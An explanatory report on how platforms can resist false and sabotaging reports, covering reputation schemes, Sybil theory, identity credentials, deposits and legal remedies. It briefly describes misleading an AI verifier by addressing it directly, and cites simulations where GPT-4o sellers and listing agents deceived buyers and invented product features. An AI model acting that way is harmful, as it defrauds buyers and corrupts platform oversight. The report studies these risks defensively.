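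Ye and Steinhardt suggest two other approaches that they did not test. The platform could give less weight to a report against a direct rival, but this works only if it can identify the rival, and a competitor could use accounts that look like customers. The platform could also require accounts to review others chosen at random, so that the attacker no longer picks the target. If an attacker controls 50 of 10,000 active accounts and three random accounts judge each claim by majority, the chance that the attacker controls the majority is less than one in 10,000. But random reviewers see only what is on the page, and would know nothing about the charger.

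All these fixes would work better if the platform could tell which accounts belong to the same person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends linking every AI agent to a human owner, and making that link visible to other agents and to the systems they use, so that many endorsements from one owner aren't mistaken for independent opinions. A platform could likewise count 50 reports from one owner's agents as one.

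### What theory says about newcomers

Researchers were studying the problem of easily created identities long before AI agents. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to verify identities, one actor can always pose as several, except under conditions that no large network meets.

If accounts must pass a test of resources, such as a computing puzzle, an actor with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. If the tests take place one after another instead of all at once, the number of accounts has no limit, because the same computer can solve the puzzle for each account in turn. Vouching does not help either. If an account gets in whenever five existing accounts vouch for it, an attacker who already has five can admit as many more as it likes.

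The company that runs a marketplace is a central authority, so Douceur's proof does not show that the marketplace's reporting system must fail. But the proof does mean that the company cannot rely on its users to identify people.

Cheng and Friedman (2005) reached a similar result for reputation scores computed from users' dealings with one another. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, summarise it as an impossibility result for *symmetric* scores, which depend only on the pattern of links between accounts. An attacker can copy the whole network using fake accounts. Because the copy has the same pattern as the original, its accounts must get the same scores, so one of them ties with the most trusted real account. According to lecture slides by Loiseau (2016), *Network Economics*, no symmetric ranking is safe even if the attacker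 can add only one account.

The theorem does not apply directly to RepVote and EscRepVote, because they base a reporter's reputation on a verifier's verdicts instead of links between users. It matters for a platform that decides whether to believe new accounts, which have no record yet, by looking at who they deal with.

The theorem need not apply to scores that start from accounts the platform already trusts. One such method, *maximum flow*, treats trust as water running from a trusted account through pipes, where the width of each pipe reflects how much two accounts have dealt with each other. An account's score is the most water that can reach it. If the attacker's accounts connect to honest ones only through a pipe of width 5, no fake account behind that pipe can score more than 5.

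Stannat and colleagues point out that maximum flow limits each fake account's score but not their total. A thousand fake accounts behind the same pipe could each score 5, or 5,000 together. RepVote adds up complainants' reputations, so it would have this weakness if it took its starting reputations from maximum flow. To prevent this, the platform would have to make all reports against one target share the same pipes, which would cap the attacker's combined weight at 5.

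Markets for AI agents already need protection from fake feedback. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied ERC-8004, a system in which agents receive public feedback scores. On the Ethereum blockchain, removing suspected Sybil feedback lowered the median score by 15.9 points among agents that also had other feedback. The inflation was concentrated among the agents that customers were most likely to choose.

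*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes ratings based on payments. It draws on 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, that AI agents made for online services over 157 days. A provider earns a rating with a particular buyer only if another buyer has paid both that provider and one that the first buyer has paid. An attacker can send money between its own accounts for little more than a transaction fee, but to connect those accounts to the buyer, it has to pay real money to a provider that the buyer already uses and that the attacker does not control.

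In a test on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost the equivalent of 20% of what those buyers spent, about 23 times as much as manipulating a standard method that recommends what similar buyers chose. The ratings also better predicted which new provider a buyer would use next. The top-rated provider was the correct one for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for a simple ranking by usage.

The protection is limited by how much buyers spend. The average buyer in the whole data set spent about $37, and a fifth of that is about $7, though the buyers in the test may have spent more. Ramji and colleagues rate providers rather than weigh accusations, but a marketplace could borrow the idea by giving more weight to complainants who have bought from several established sellers. Complaints from first-time buyers would then count for little, a common problem for newcomers.

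In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), Resnick and Sami worked out how large that loss has to be. They designed an algorithm called the Influence Limiter for systems that recommend products from users' ratings. It measures whether each user's ratings have made the system's predictions better or worse, and limits the harm the user's next rating can do to the good that user has done so far, plus a small allowance of *c*/*n*. An attacker with *n* accounts can therefore do at most *c* in total damage.

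New users start with only that allowance, so the system ignores most of what they contribute at first. The information it loses from each honest user grows in proportion to log(*n*/*c*). With *c* set to 1, preparing for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand doubles the loss. Resnick and Sami proved that no other design can do better by more than a constant factor. To withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, a system would have to discard everything its honest users contributed.

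For regular users, the loss is as mild as the logarithm suggests, because it is a fixed total spread over everything they ever rate. A trademark owner who reports counterfeits every week would soon make up for it, but a customer who complains once in five years would lose nearly all influence. Marketplaces depend on such customers for facts that are not on the page, so a strict limit on newcomers discards some of the reports marketplaces most need. The alternative is to limit *n* by making accounts more expensive or harder to get.

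### When the verifier is wrong

In all of Ye and Steinhardt's designs except Naive, the outcome depends on a model that reads text written by people or agents with something to gain. The complainant writes the reason for the report, and the accused writes the posts or listings that the verifier examines. Either may mislead the model by presenting a claim as settled fact or by addressing the model directly. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could target the verifier, but did not test this.

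If a persuasive complaint raised the verifier's error rate from 2% to 10%, the 50 new accounts would almost certainly cause a wrongful removal. Checking each claim once would hold the risk at 10%, which is still high for a seller whose income depends on one listing. The platform could have the model judge the listing first without the complainant's reason, then with it. If the verdict changes, a person should look at the case. This requires an extra check, and some honest reports would also go to a person, because the reason may point out a violation the model had missed.

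An agent working for a rule-breaker could get honest reporters penalized without filing any reports itself. If the rule-breaker's listing misleads the verifier, the listing stays up and the reports against it are recorded as false. Backfire would then remove the honest reporters from the platform, and EscRepVote would halve the reputation of any newcomer among them.

A verifier that is merely unsure can do the same damage. In Ye and Steinhardt's designs, only a score of 1 makes a report valid, and a listing seldom contains enough evidence to prove that a charger overheats. Suppose a complainant files ten true reports, and the verifier confirms five and cannot decide the other five. If the platform treats the undecided reports as false, EscRepVote gives the complainant a reputation of 7/53, or 0.13. If it leaves them out, the reputation is 7/8, or 0.88. Leaving them out is fairer, but an attacker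 could then make only unprovable accusations without risking its reputation. The platform would have to ensure that such accusations alone never lead to removal, however many arrive.

Some platforms have no verifier and judge users by whether they agree with one another. X, formerly Twitter, lets volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. In September 2022 it began to tie the right to write notes to how often a volunteer's past ratings had matched the final outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after the change, sorting raters into a larger and a smaller camp by which notes they tended to find helpful. The smaller camp's share fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained in it moved closer to the centre. Raters in the smaller camp also turned away from controversial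 subjects, where their share of ratings fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

Alimohammadi and colleagues explain this as strategic conformity, in which people report a mix of what they think and what they expect the verdict to be. X also relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about that time, which could have contributed. But volunteers who had joined before the change shifted more than those who joined afterwards, so the arrival of new members does not fully explain the shift.

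Reporter reputation creates the same temptation if it rewards agreement with a verifier that has a blind spot. Complainants who want to protect their scores would learn to report only what the verifier usually upholds. Shoppers might stop reporting a well-known brand because complaints about it always fail, even if some of its products are dangerous.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by consistency instead. Their method estimates each person's usual leanings and gives more weight to people whose ratings stay close to what those leanings predict, so someone who consistently disagrees with the majority keeps full influence. On X's data, this reduced the median error in predicting the following week's ratings by 28%, and the mean error by 6%. They tested how well the method predicts ratings, but not how well it resists attackers. An agent that reports every competitor of one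 shop, and nobody else, could be very consistent, so the method might give its reports a lot of weight.

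## Do deposits and identity checks keep attackers out?

Identity checks and deposits can stop an attacker who needs many cheap accounts. They do much less against an attacker who needs only one convincing legal notice, and both turn away some honest complainants. Reporter reputation fails when a new account costs 12 cents. A platform can raise that price, but this may deter a customer who files one report in five years, about an overheating charger.

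### Proof of purchase

A platform that accepts reviews only from confirmed buyers makes a saboteur buy the product for each review, so the protection depends on the product's price. The attack in the earlier example took 40 purchases of a $25 product and cost about $1,070. The same attack on a $3 phone case would cost about $130.

A verified-purchase rule works better against sabotage than against self-promotion, because a seller who recruits people to buy and review its own product gets most of the purchase price back, and their reviews still count as verified.

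Requiring proof of purchase also shuts out people with truthful reviews or reports. Someone who paid cash in a shop, or whom a hotel turned away at the desk, may have no record that the platform can check. A trademark owner who spots a counterfeit has usually bought nothing from the seller. For reports, a platform could ask for an order number only when the accusation concerns the delivered product, such as a charger that overheated. It wouldn't need one for a banned claim in a product description, which anyone can check without buying the product.

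### Rate limits and shared phone numbers

A rate limit caps how many reports one complainant can file in a given period. Mozilla's proposal *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) argues that such limits make sense only if they depend on something an attacker can't cheaply multiply. If each account can file five reports a month, an attacker with 50 accounts can file 250.

Platforms often use phone numbers for this, but one number can support several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, worked out how much this saves an attacker. Suppose a number costs *K* and supports *m* accounts, and each account needs further work costing *c*. A platform that assumes one number per account expects the attacker to pay *K* + *c* for each. The attacker actually pays

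*K* / *m* + *c*.

If a phone number costs $1 and can verify five accounts, and the other work costs 5 cents per account, each account costs 25 cents instead of the $1.05 it would cost with its own number. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues found that cost estimates that ignored this reuse were 1.6 to 4.3 times too high. They cite an earlier study of Google accounts in which 58% of abusive accounts were tied to phone numbers with five or more accounts.

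Making phone numbers more expensive mainly hurts honest users. If the price doubles to $2, someone who wants one account pays $1 more, while the attacker pays only 20 cents more per account. Capping the accounts per number works better. With a cap of one, the attacker pays the full $1.05 per account, and an honest user with one account pays nothing extra.

The cap on accounts per phone number locks out relatives who share a phone. Maleki and colleagues also leave out the reuse of a number over time. To prevent reuse, a platform would have to count a number's past accounts toward the cap, and then an honest person who receives a reassigned number could find it already used up.

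### Proof of being one person

A *personhood credential* lets people show a website that they are human without revealing who they are. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a design study, describes three parties: the user, an issuer that checks the user, and the service that accepts the credential. If each person could get only one, the attacker who filed 50 false reports from 50 new accounts would need credentials from 50 people.

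Such a credential could also help honest newcomers. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* summarises work by Friedman and Resnick, who showed that a community has to distrust newcomers when new identities are cheap, and that this distrust is wasteful. The exception is a free identity that its owner cannot replace. With such identities, a platform could give a first complaint real weight without charging for it.

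Issuers have tried several ways to check that someone is a distinct person. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, scans people's irises and says it has verified about 18 million people, according to *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026). Porcelli proposes using the digital identity wallet that every EU member state must offer by the end of 2026.

In Porcelli's design, the wallet shows a government-issued identity record to an issuer. The user's browser then generates a batch of random numbers and disguises them, and the issuer signs them without being able to read them. The browser removes the disguise and later spends one signed number, called a token, to open a session on a website. The site can check the signature but can't tell whose token it is, even if it compares records with the issuer. If the issuer gives each person *k* tokens per period, nobody can appear on a site as more than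 *k* visitors in that period. If a site accepts three issuers that each give out ten tokens, one person could appear as up to 30 visitors.

Today's wallets cannot enforce this limit. The issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates, and users can delete one pseudonym and get another. The EU's technical framework still requires a limit on pseudonyms, but Porcelli notes that the current concept does not support it.

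Even a perfect limit would not stop people from lending their credentials. *zk-X509* (2026), a proposal for anonymous identity checks based on existing digital certificates, acknowledges that cryptography cannot prevent this. Legal liability for misuse may deter some holders. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) states that the guarantees of personhood systems hold only if people can't resell or share credentials and automated agents can't generate them.

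Idena, which verified people through tests they all took at the same time, shows how identity checks can fail. Porcelli cites research that found hidden pools of accounts. In most of these pools, an operator used other people's keys, sometimes paying those people. In May 2022, 23 operators held at least roughly 40% of Idena's accounts.

AI agents can now recruit people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined 303 tasks on a marketplace where agents hire people. Programs posted 32.7% of them, and the abuses included credential fraud. Porcelli gives a median price of $25 for such tasks. If a borrowed identity cost that much, 50 false reports from 50 people would cost $1,250, compared with about $6 for 50 phone verifications. The higher cost would protect many small shops, but a single legal notice sent under one borrowed identity would still cost only $25.

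Fraudsters were reportedly buying iris scans to register on World's system, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* (2023). In February 2025, Brazil's data protection authority barred the company behind World from paying people for their scans, according to Global Voices' *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025). Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* reports that World is banned or facing enforcement in places including Spain, Kenya and South Korea, though its new partners include Shopify and Zoom. A marketplace that relied on World's system could lose honest complainants wherever regulators block it.

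The European design shuts out people from other countries who have no EU identity record and anyone without a suitable device. A worldwide marketplace would need another way to admit them, and attackers would use it too.

Anonymous tokens protect victims who fear retaliation, because the platform never learns their names, but they also protect abusers. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft from the IETF, which sets internet standards, allows rate limits for anonymous agents but rules out lists of banned agents and audits of what agents did.

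A platform could ask for a token when someone opens an account, then track that account's reputation as a reporter. But if everyone receives a new token each month, a banned complainant can return twelve times a year.

### Credentials for agents

*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of technical standards, explains that people prove who they are with their bodies, devices or secrets, and that these proofs depend on a person being hard to clone. An AI agent has no body to scan, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that operators can copy one at almost no cost, so the number of agents reveals little about how many people are behind them.

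Most proposals therefore connect the agent to its owner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that cover only certain actions, expire after a time and cannot be transferred between agents. The credentials should also let others check whom they are dealing with and trace harmful actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that each person should have at most one root credential, so that an owner can't split a group of agents among several identities.

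Payment companies are already building systems like this. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol in which an agent carries a signed record of what its user authorised, and a Visa protocol that authenticates agents to merchants. A marketplace could ask for a signed permission to file infringement reports on behalf of a named brand, which would make it hard for the brand to claim that its agent had acted without approval.

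AI companies could also vouch for their users. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) suggests that an AI company give each user a limited supply of tokens, so that a website can limit one abusive user without blocking all the company's customers. An AI company that gave out too many tokens would risk losing the token issuer's trust. Mozilla suggests that an agent could instead carry its user's credentials, which would leave the user accountable for what the agent does.

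These credentials would help most with accidents. If the false homicide tip in Philadelphia had carried one, the police could have traced it to Anthropic instead of waiting 81 days for the company to contact them. But a saboteur can leave the credential off and let the agent use a person's account. In Porcelli's system, a site can't detect whether a person or the person's program opened a page.

Some systems officially support this kind of delegation. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes software that lets verified people pass their World ID to agents. The software can show that a person backs an agent, but a borrowed identity would pass the same check.

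If platforms refused all agents without credentials, they would shut out people who run their own software and have no company to vouch for them. Workers who want to use an agent to report their employer might also stay silent if the agent's credential named them.

### What a deposit would have to cost

A deposit makes the complainant stake money on a report. The platform returns the money if the verifier upholds the report and keeps it otherwise. Results from real marketplaces are hard to find, so the case for deposits rests mainly on arithmetic and simulations.

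Suppose a false report fools the verifier 2% of the time, and removing the rival's listing is worth $1,000 to the attacker. Each false report is then worth $20 on average. With a deposit of *D*, the attacker loses *D* in the other 98% of cases, so the attack loses money on average when 0.98 × *D* is more than $20, which means a deposit above $20.41.

An honest customer who reports a dangerous charger might win 70% of the time and value its removal at $5. With a $20.41 deposit, this customer expects to gain $3.50 and lose $6.12, so reporting isn't worth it. The customer would accept a deposit of at most $11.67, so no single deposit can stop this attacker without also stopping the customer.

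More generally, let *p* be the attacker's chance of success and *G* the gain, and let *q* be the honest user's chance of success and *V* the value of the outcome to that user. A deposit separates the two only if

*p* × *G* / (1 − *p*) < *D* < *q* × *V* / (1 − *q*).

A more accurate verifier can make this possible by raising *q* and lowering *p*. The table gives the smallest deposit that deters the attacker and how often an honest user with $5 at stake must win to find that deposit acceptable.

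| Attacker's chance of success | Gain from removal | Deposit needed | Honest user must win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,000 | $20 | 80% |
| 10% | $1,000 | $111 | 96% |
| 2% | $50,000 | $1,020 | 99.5% |

The last row could describe a best-selling product in December. If the platform bases deposits on the target's sales, the products that could injure the most people become the most expensive to report.

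### Refunds, rising deposits and deposits for businesses

The platform could refund the deposit when the verifier cannot decide, and keep it only when the verifier finds the report false. Suppose the verifier wrongly finds 5% of honest reports false and cannot decide another 25%. An honest customer then expects to lose only $1.02 of a $20.41 deposit and has reason to report.

Attackers benefit from refunds too. If half of their failed reports end undecided, the deposit has to double to $40.82 to deter them. The honest customer's expected loss rises to $2.04, still below the expected gain of $3.50. But if attackers can make every failed report end undecided, no deposit will deter them.

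A refundable deposit also excludes people who have no bank card or can't spare $20. Deposits from abroad would create the same extra payment work that discouraged the cURL project from charging fees.

The platform could instead pay for each report it upholds. In the first example, a reward of about $3.75 would let the honest customer break even and would add less than 8 cents to the average value of a false report. But people could then list forbidden products themselves and collect rewards for reporting them.

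Most customers rarely report anything, so a platform could make the first report free and raise the deposit for each later one. If the deposit rises by $1 each time, the attacker in the example can profitably file 21 reports, with a 35% chance that at least one succeeds. If it starts at $1 for the second report and doubles after that, the attacker can profitably file only six, and the chance falls to 11%. Doubling would also require a trademark owner to deposit $1,024 for a twelfth report, so it makes more sense to raise the deposit only after rejected reports. Under any of these schedules, an attacker with 50 new accounts gets 50 free reports, so the platform still needs some way to tell that one person controls them.

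Platforms could instead require deposits only from businesses, which have more money than customers and more to gain from sabotage. A $20 deposit on each of the 3,850 takedown requests that Amazon attributes to the Sidesk account would have tied up $77,000. A dishonest seller could still report a rival from a customer account, unless the platform asks customers for proof of purchase.

Deposits are harder to require for legal notices. The DMCA does not require a deposit with a copyright notice, so a platform that ignored notices without one could lose its protection from liability. Platforms could more easily require deposits in voluntary programmes that give brands faster removals, such as Amazon's Project Zero, but a small brand with 100 counterfeits to report would still have $2,000 tied up until the platform had checked them.

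### Sellers who stake money on their claims

Researchers have tested a related idea on sellers. A *warrant* is a sum that someone stakes on a claim and forfeits if another person shows the claim to be false. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a marketplace in which OpenAI's GPT-4o played ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. They ran each condition five times. The prices were fixed:

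| | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to make | $4 | $2 |
| Price | $8 | $3 |
| Value to the buyer | $12 | $4 |

Sellers could advertise a low-quality product as high quality and earn $6 instead of the $4 from an honest sale. Buyers learned the true quality after paying and could then rate the seller. Only buyers could rate, as on a platform that accepts only verified reviews.

In the market with ratings alone, Lei and colleagues put five questions to every seller in each round, outside the game, with two possible answers to each. When they asked sellers to imagine a final round after which their reputation would disappear, all of them chose to sell low quality. In other answers:

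- 63.4% would drop a bad record and start again with a new identity.
- 43.4% would cheat at the start, before buyers had any ratings to go on.
- 23.2% would cut prices to build a good reputation quickly.
- 16.2% would cheat while new ratings were not yet visible.

The wording of the questions probably influenced these answers. The question about a new identity stated that sellers had already committed fraud. Cutting prices is not dishonest in itself, and sellers in this market could not set prices. The sellers' behaviour is better evidence. In the same runs, 26.2% of the units they listed were low-quality products advertised as high quality, and they reset their identities about 11 times per run.

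In a second market, sellers could also attach a warrant to a listing, with an $8 stake on a claim of high quality. A buyer who received low quality could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. The seller's profit on each unit was

profit = *P*(advertised quality) − *C*(true quality) − *δ* × *E*(advertised quality),

where *P* is the price, *C* the cost of making the product and *E* the stake, and *δ* is 1 if a buyer's challenge succeeds and 0 otherwise. Cheating with a warrant therefore earned $6 if nobody challenged it and lost $2 if somebody did. If buyers challenge a share *x* of these sales, cheating earns 6 − 8*x* on average, which is less than the honest $4 when *x* is above one in four.

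| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' net benefit | $776 | $1,485 |

Deception fell by about 70%, and both buyers and sellers gained. However, the reported profits suggest that no seller forfeited a stake. In the market with warrants, sellers earned $4 on each of 364.6 honest high-quality sales, $1 on each of 83 honest low-quality sales and $6 on each of 14 deceptive sales, which adds up to exactly the reported $1,625.40. Either the deceptive sellers didn't attach warrants to their listings, or buyers didn't challenge them, or the totals leave out the penalties.

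Warrants were optional, and buyers had so much money that every product sold regardless of the seller's ratings. A seller interested only in profit would have kept cheating without a warrant. The GPT-4o sellers mostly did not, so reading about the penalty in their instructions may have affected them more than the penalty itself. A determined attacker may respond differently.

Lei and colleagues also posted messages to the sellers about financial pressure. Warrants cut deceptive sales from 7.4 to zero after a message about higher platform fees, and from 9.6 to 1.0 after one about debt. After a message about a price war, deceptive sales were 9.8 without warrants and 8.0 with them, too close to show a difference. Prices in the simulation never changed, even after the price-war message.

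All three ratings-only markets with such messages had fewer deceptive sales than the market with warrants and no messages. Changing what the sellers read therefore affected deception about as much as the warrants did.

### Would warrants work for reports?

Lei and colleagues tested stakes on sellers' claims about their own products, which are easier to settle than reports. In their simulation, the buyer knew the true quality and a justified challenge always succeeded, so an honest seller never lost a stake. The honest customer in the deposit example, by contrast, loses 30% of the time. The result supports warrants on claims that someone can test after delivery, such as a promise that a watch is waterproof, but it only weakly supports making customers stake money on reports. It may also carry over to a brand's claim to own a trademark, which a platform can check in a register.

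Rivals could also abuse warrants if the verifier makes mistakes. At the simulation's prices, a rival could buy an honest seller's product for $8, pay $1 to challenge it, present a worse item as the one delivered and collect the $8 stake. The rival would keep the product for a net $1, and the seller would lose $4.

### Penalties based on complaints

A platform can also make sellers pay through their reputation, without a stake. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied AI agents that write product listings and compete for buyers. With instructions to be honest, the agents still invented 63–80% of the features they added when they were under competitive pressure. The simulated platform could not check the products and saw only complaints. After each round, it lowered a seller's reputation by

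*c* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

where *D* is the complaint rate, *τ* an allowance for mistaken complaints, *r* the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and *c* and *λ* set how severe the penalty is. Yang and colleagues set *τ* at about 7.5% and *λ* at about 3.6. The same excess of complaints therefore costs a seller with a perfect reputation 4.6 times as much as one with none. They chose this because they assumed that buyers check trusted sellers less carefully and complain less often when misled.

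Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89–96% under the other penalties tested. But the penalty alone barely changed what the agents wrote. They invented much less only when, after their score fell, the system also sent them a note prompting them to reconsider what they had done. An agent that files false reports might likewise ignore lost deposits until its owner notices the charges.

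Yang and colleagues treated false complaints as random mistakes and left colluding merchants to future work, but a rival's complaints would not be random. Suppose an honest shop has 200 orders and ten mistaken complaints. A rival who places six orders and complains about each raises the complaint rate from 5% to 7.8%, just above the allowance. Every further complaint then lowers the shop's reputation, and the drop is larger when the reputation is better. On a $25 product, those six orders cost about $150 before tax. If the platform accepted complaints without proof of purchase, the rival could file all six from new accounts for about $1.

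## What protects a business that is falsely accused?

An honest business is safest on a platform that checks an accusation before acting on it, or that takes only steps it can quickly undo. The law works more slowly. EU law entitles the accused business to an explanation and an appeal, and American copyright law makes a platform restore material after two to three weeks if the complainant does not sue. American and British bans on fake reviews also cover those that attack rivals, but most of the cases regulators have publicised involve businesses that inflated their own ratings.

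### Act first or check first?

Checking an accusation takes time. If the platform removes the listing before checking, an innocent seller loses sales in the meantime, but if it leaves the listing up, customers can keep buying a product that may break the rules.

Let *q* be the chance that the accusation is true, *H* the daily harm from leaving a bad listing up, and *L* the daily loss to an innocent seller whose listing is down. Removing first costs (1 − *q*) × *L* a day on average, and checking first costs *q* × *H*. Removing first is therefore better when

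*q* > *L* / (*L* + *H*).

The length of the check drops out, because both costs grow by the day. In these invented examples, the innocent seller would lose $250 a day:

| Accusation | Daily harm if true | Remove first if the chance it is true exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The charger catches fire | $5,000 | 5% |
| The shoes are counterfeit | $500 | 33% |
| The seller copied a photograph | $20 | 93% |

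The charger's figure assumes 50 sales a day, a 1 in 10,000 chance that a charger injures someone, and a cost of $1 million per injury.

The formula treats *q* as fixed, but attackers choose the accusations that get the fastest response. Amazon sellers did this when they burned one another's products after the hoverboard fires. Suppose a platform receives ten true fire reports and ten false ones a month, so *q* is 50%. If agents raise the number of false reports to 390, *q* falls to 2.5% and removing first no longer makes sense. The platform could keep *q* high by acting immediately only on reports that include an order number and a photograph of the damage.

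Platforms can most easily justify acting on a report immediately when the harm would be hard to repair, as with dangerous products, pages that steal passwords and intimate images published without consent. Immediate action is also reasonable when the platform can confirm the claim in seconds. Disputes over copyright, trademarks, patents and product descriptions mostly concern money, which the loser could repay later, so the platform should normally check those claims before acting. However, the DMCA pushes platforms to remove material reported for copyright infringement before checking the claim.

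### Steps a platform can undo

If a platform cannot wait for a verdict, it can place a short *hold*, which hides the listing for a fixed time and ends automatically unless a verifier confirms the violation. A two-day hold would cost the seller in the example $500. Because slow reviews would let bad listings return instead of keeping good ones hidden, the platform has a reason to review quickly. It must also refuse repeat holds for the same accusation. Otherwise, an agent could keep the listing hidden for all of December by filing a report every two days. The 16 reports would cost less than $3 at the earlier prices.

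When the hold ends, the platform should also restore the listing's search position, because few customers will see it on page five of the results.

For a suspected counterfeit, the platform could let sales continue but hold the seller's proceeds until the check is done. That would protect buyers' money and do little harm to an honest seller with savings, though a small shop might run out of cash to buy stock. It would not protect buyers from a dangerous charger, which would stay on sale.

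A warning label can harm a business even if its listing stays up. Yelp's alerts reduced trust in the businesses that carried them, so labeling a seller as fraudulent can harm it before anyone has decided the case. A neutral notice that the platform is checking a complaint would probably do less damage.

Freezing a shop's displayed rating can protect it from a sudden burst of false reviews. If a shop with 100 reviews averaging 4.5 stars gets 20 one-star reviews overnight, its average drops to 3.9. The platform could keep showing 4.5 until it has checked the new reviews. A freeze also works against planted praise, and the platform does not have to decide who ordered the reviews. But if the complaints are honest, buyers would keep seeing 4.5 stars after the shop had sold a bad batch.

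Google already uses warning labels and review freezes, but as penalties. In January 2025 it gave formal promises (undertakings) to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). According to the CMA, Google must put a prominent warning on the profile of any UK business that it finds boosting its rating with fake reviews, and stop the business from receiving new ones. Repeat offenders lose all their reviews for six months or more. Whether the victim of a "five-star bomb" is penalised depends on how Google decides who was responsible for the fake praise. It would be safer to freeze the rating on suspicion and add the warning only after finding evidence that the business had ordered the reviews.

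### What EU law gives the accused

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets out platforms' duties to both the person who makes a report and the person reported. Under Article 16, anyone can report illegal content electronically. The report should explain the problem and identify the exact page, and the complainant normally has to give a name and email address and state a good-faith belief that the report is accurate.

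Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to give reasons to any user whose content or account it restricts. The reasons must cover the facts the platform relied on, the law or rule it applied, whether it used automation, and how to appeal. They must also say whether the decision followed a report, which victims of false reports often never learn. The platform names the complainant only if that is strictly necessary, so a seller will usually know that somebody complained but not who.

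Article 20 gives users at least six months to appeal to the platform for free. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and software alone may not make them. Complainants can also appeal when the platform rejects their reports, so a saboteur can ask for a second review.

A user who is still unhappy can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21. The platform has to take part in good faith, but the body's decision does not bind it. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are generally exempt from Articles 20 to 23.

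Article 22 requires platforms to give priority to reports from *trusted flaggers*, organisations that a national regulator chooses for their expertise, accuracy and independence from the platforms. The regulator can withdraw the status from an organisation that keeps sending poor reports. Trade associations can apply, so the regulator also has to watch for any that favour their members over other sellers. The platform still decides whether to remove the reported content, whereas Amazon's Project Zero lets brands take listings down themselves.

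Article 23, reproduced in Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse*, requires a platform to warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded reports or appeals, then stop processing their submissions for a reasonable time. The Google notices with "TESTTT" in the company field would count as manifestly unfounded, but a well-written accusation that takes an hour to disprove probably would not. An attacker who uses each account only once would also avoid the warning, because the duty covers only frequent submitters.

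### How often appeals succeed

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, about 12,400 of them within its remit. It made about 10,300 decisions, and in the 2,907 cases where it could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

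That figure mixes users who wanted their own posts back with people who wanted someone else's removed. For a falsely accused business, the relevant numbers are lower:

| Type of dispute | Cases in which the body saw the content | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| The platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| The platform left reported content up | Over 2,100 | 63% |

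People appeal mainly when they think they have a case, so the 52% figure does not show that platforms get half of all removals wrong. Platforms also influenced the sample by sending the content in only some cases. If they were more willing to send it when they had a good defence, the other appellants were right more than 52% of the time.

The overturn rate was highest, at 65%, for removals under rules on restricted goods and services, the category closest to ordinary commerce. That figure is based on 100 cases.

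Suspended users mostly got no real review. The Centre had the remit to hear more than 5,000 of their disputes, but by the end of March it had received the content and reached a decision in fewer than 3% of them. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 suspension cases on Facebook and Instagram. When a platform sends nothing, the Centre usually decides for the user by default, and these default decisions made up 72% of all its decisions. A default decision contains no reasoning for the platform to respond to, and the Centre does not consistently learn whether platforms carry out its decisions.

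The average decision took 65 days. A seller losing $250 a day would lose $16,250 in that time, and the platform could still refuse to follow the decision. A Czech photographer who appealed in December 2025 over a wrongly removed picture got it back in March 2026.

The Centre also does not accept disputes about copyright or impersonation. This rules out cases like the false copyright notices used against Tanzanian activists and the invented impersonators used against Vietnamese activists. The Centre does not cover marketplaces such as Amazon either.

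### The counter-notice in American copyright law

In the United States, a seller or creator who loses material to a false copyright notice can send the platform a *counter-notice*. The counter-notice must identify the removed material and state, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The sender must also give a name, address and phone number and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court.

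The platform passes the counter-notice to the complainant. To keep its protection from liability, it must restore the material between 10 and 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the complainant has told it about a lawsuit to stop the infringement. If a false notice took down a listing on 1 December 2026 and the seller sent a counter-notice the next day, the listing would return between 16 and 22 December, after most of the Christmas shopping.

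This procedure eventually stops most bluffs, because a false complainant has to go to court to keep the material down. But a rival who wants the listing gone only for December doesn't need to win the dispute. The counter-notice also gives the complainant the sender's name and address, which may deter an activist or anyone with a violent ex-partner.

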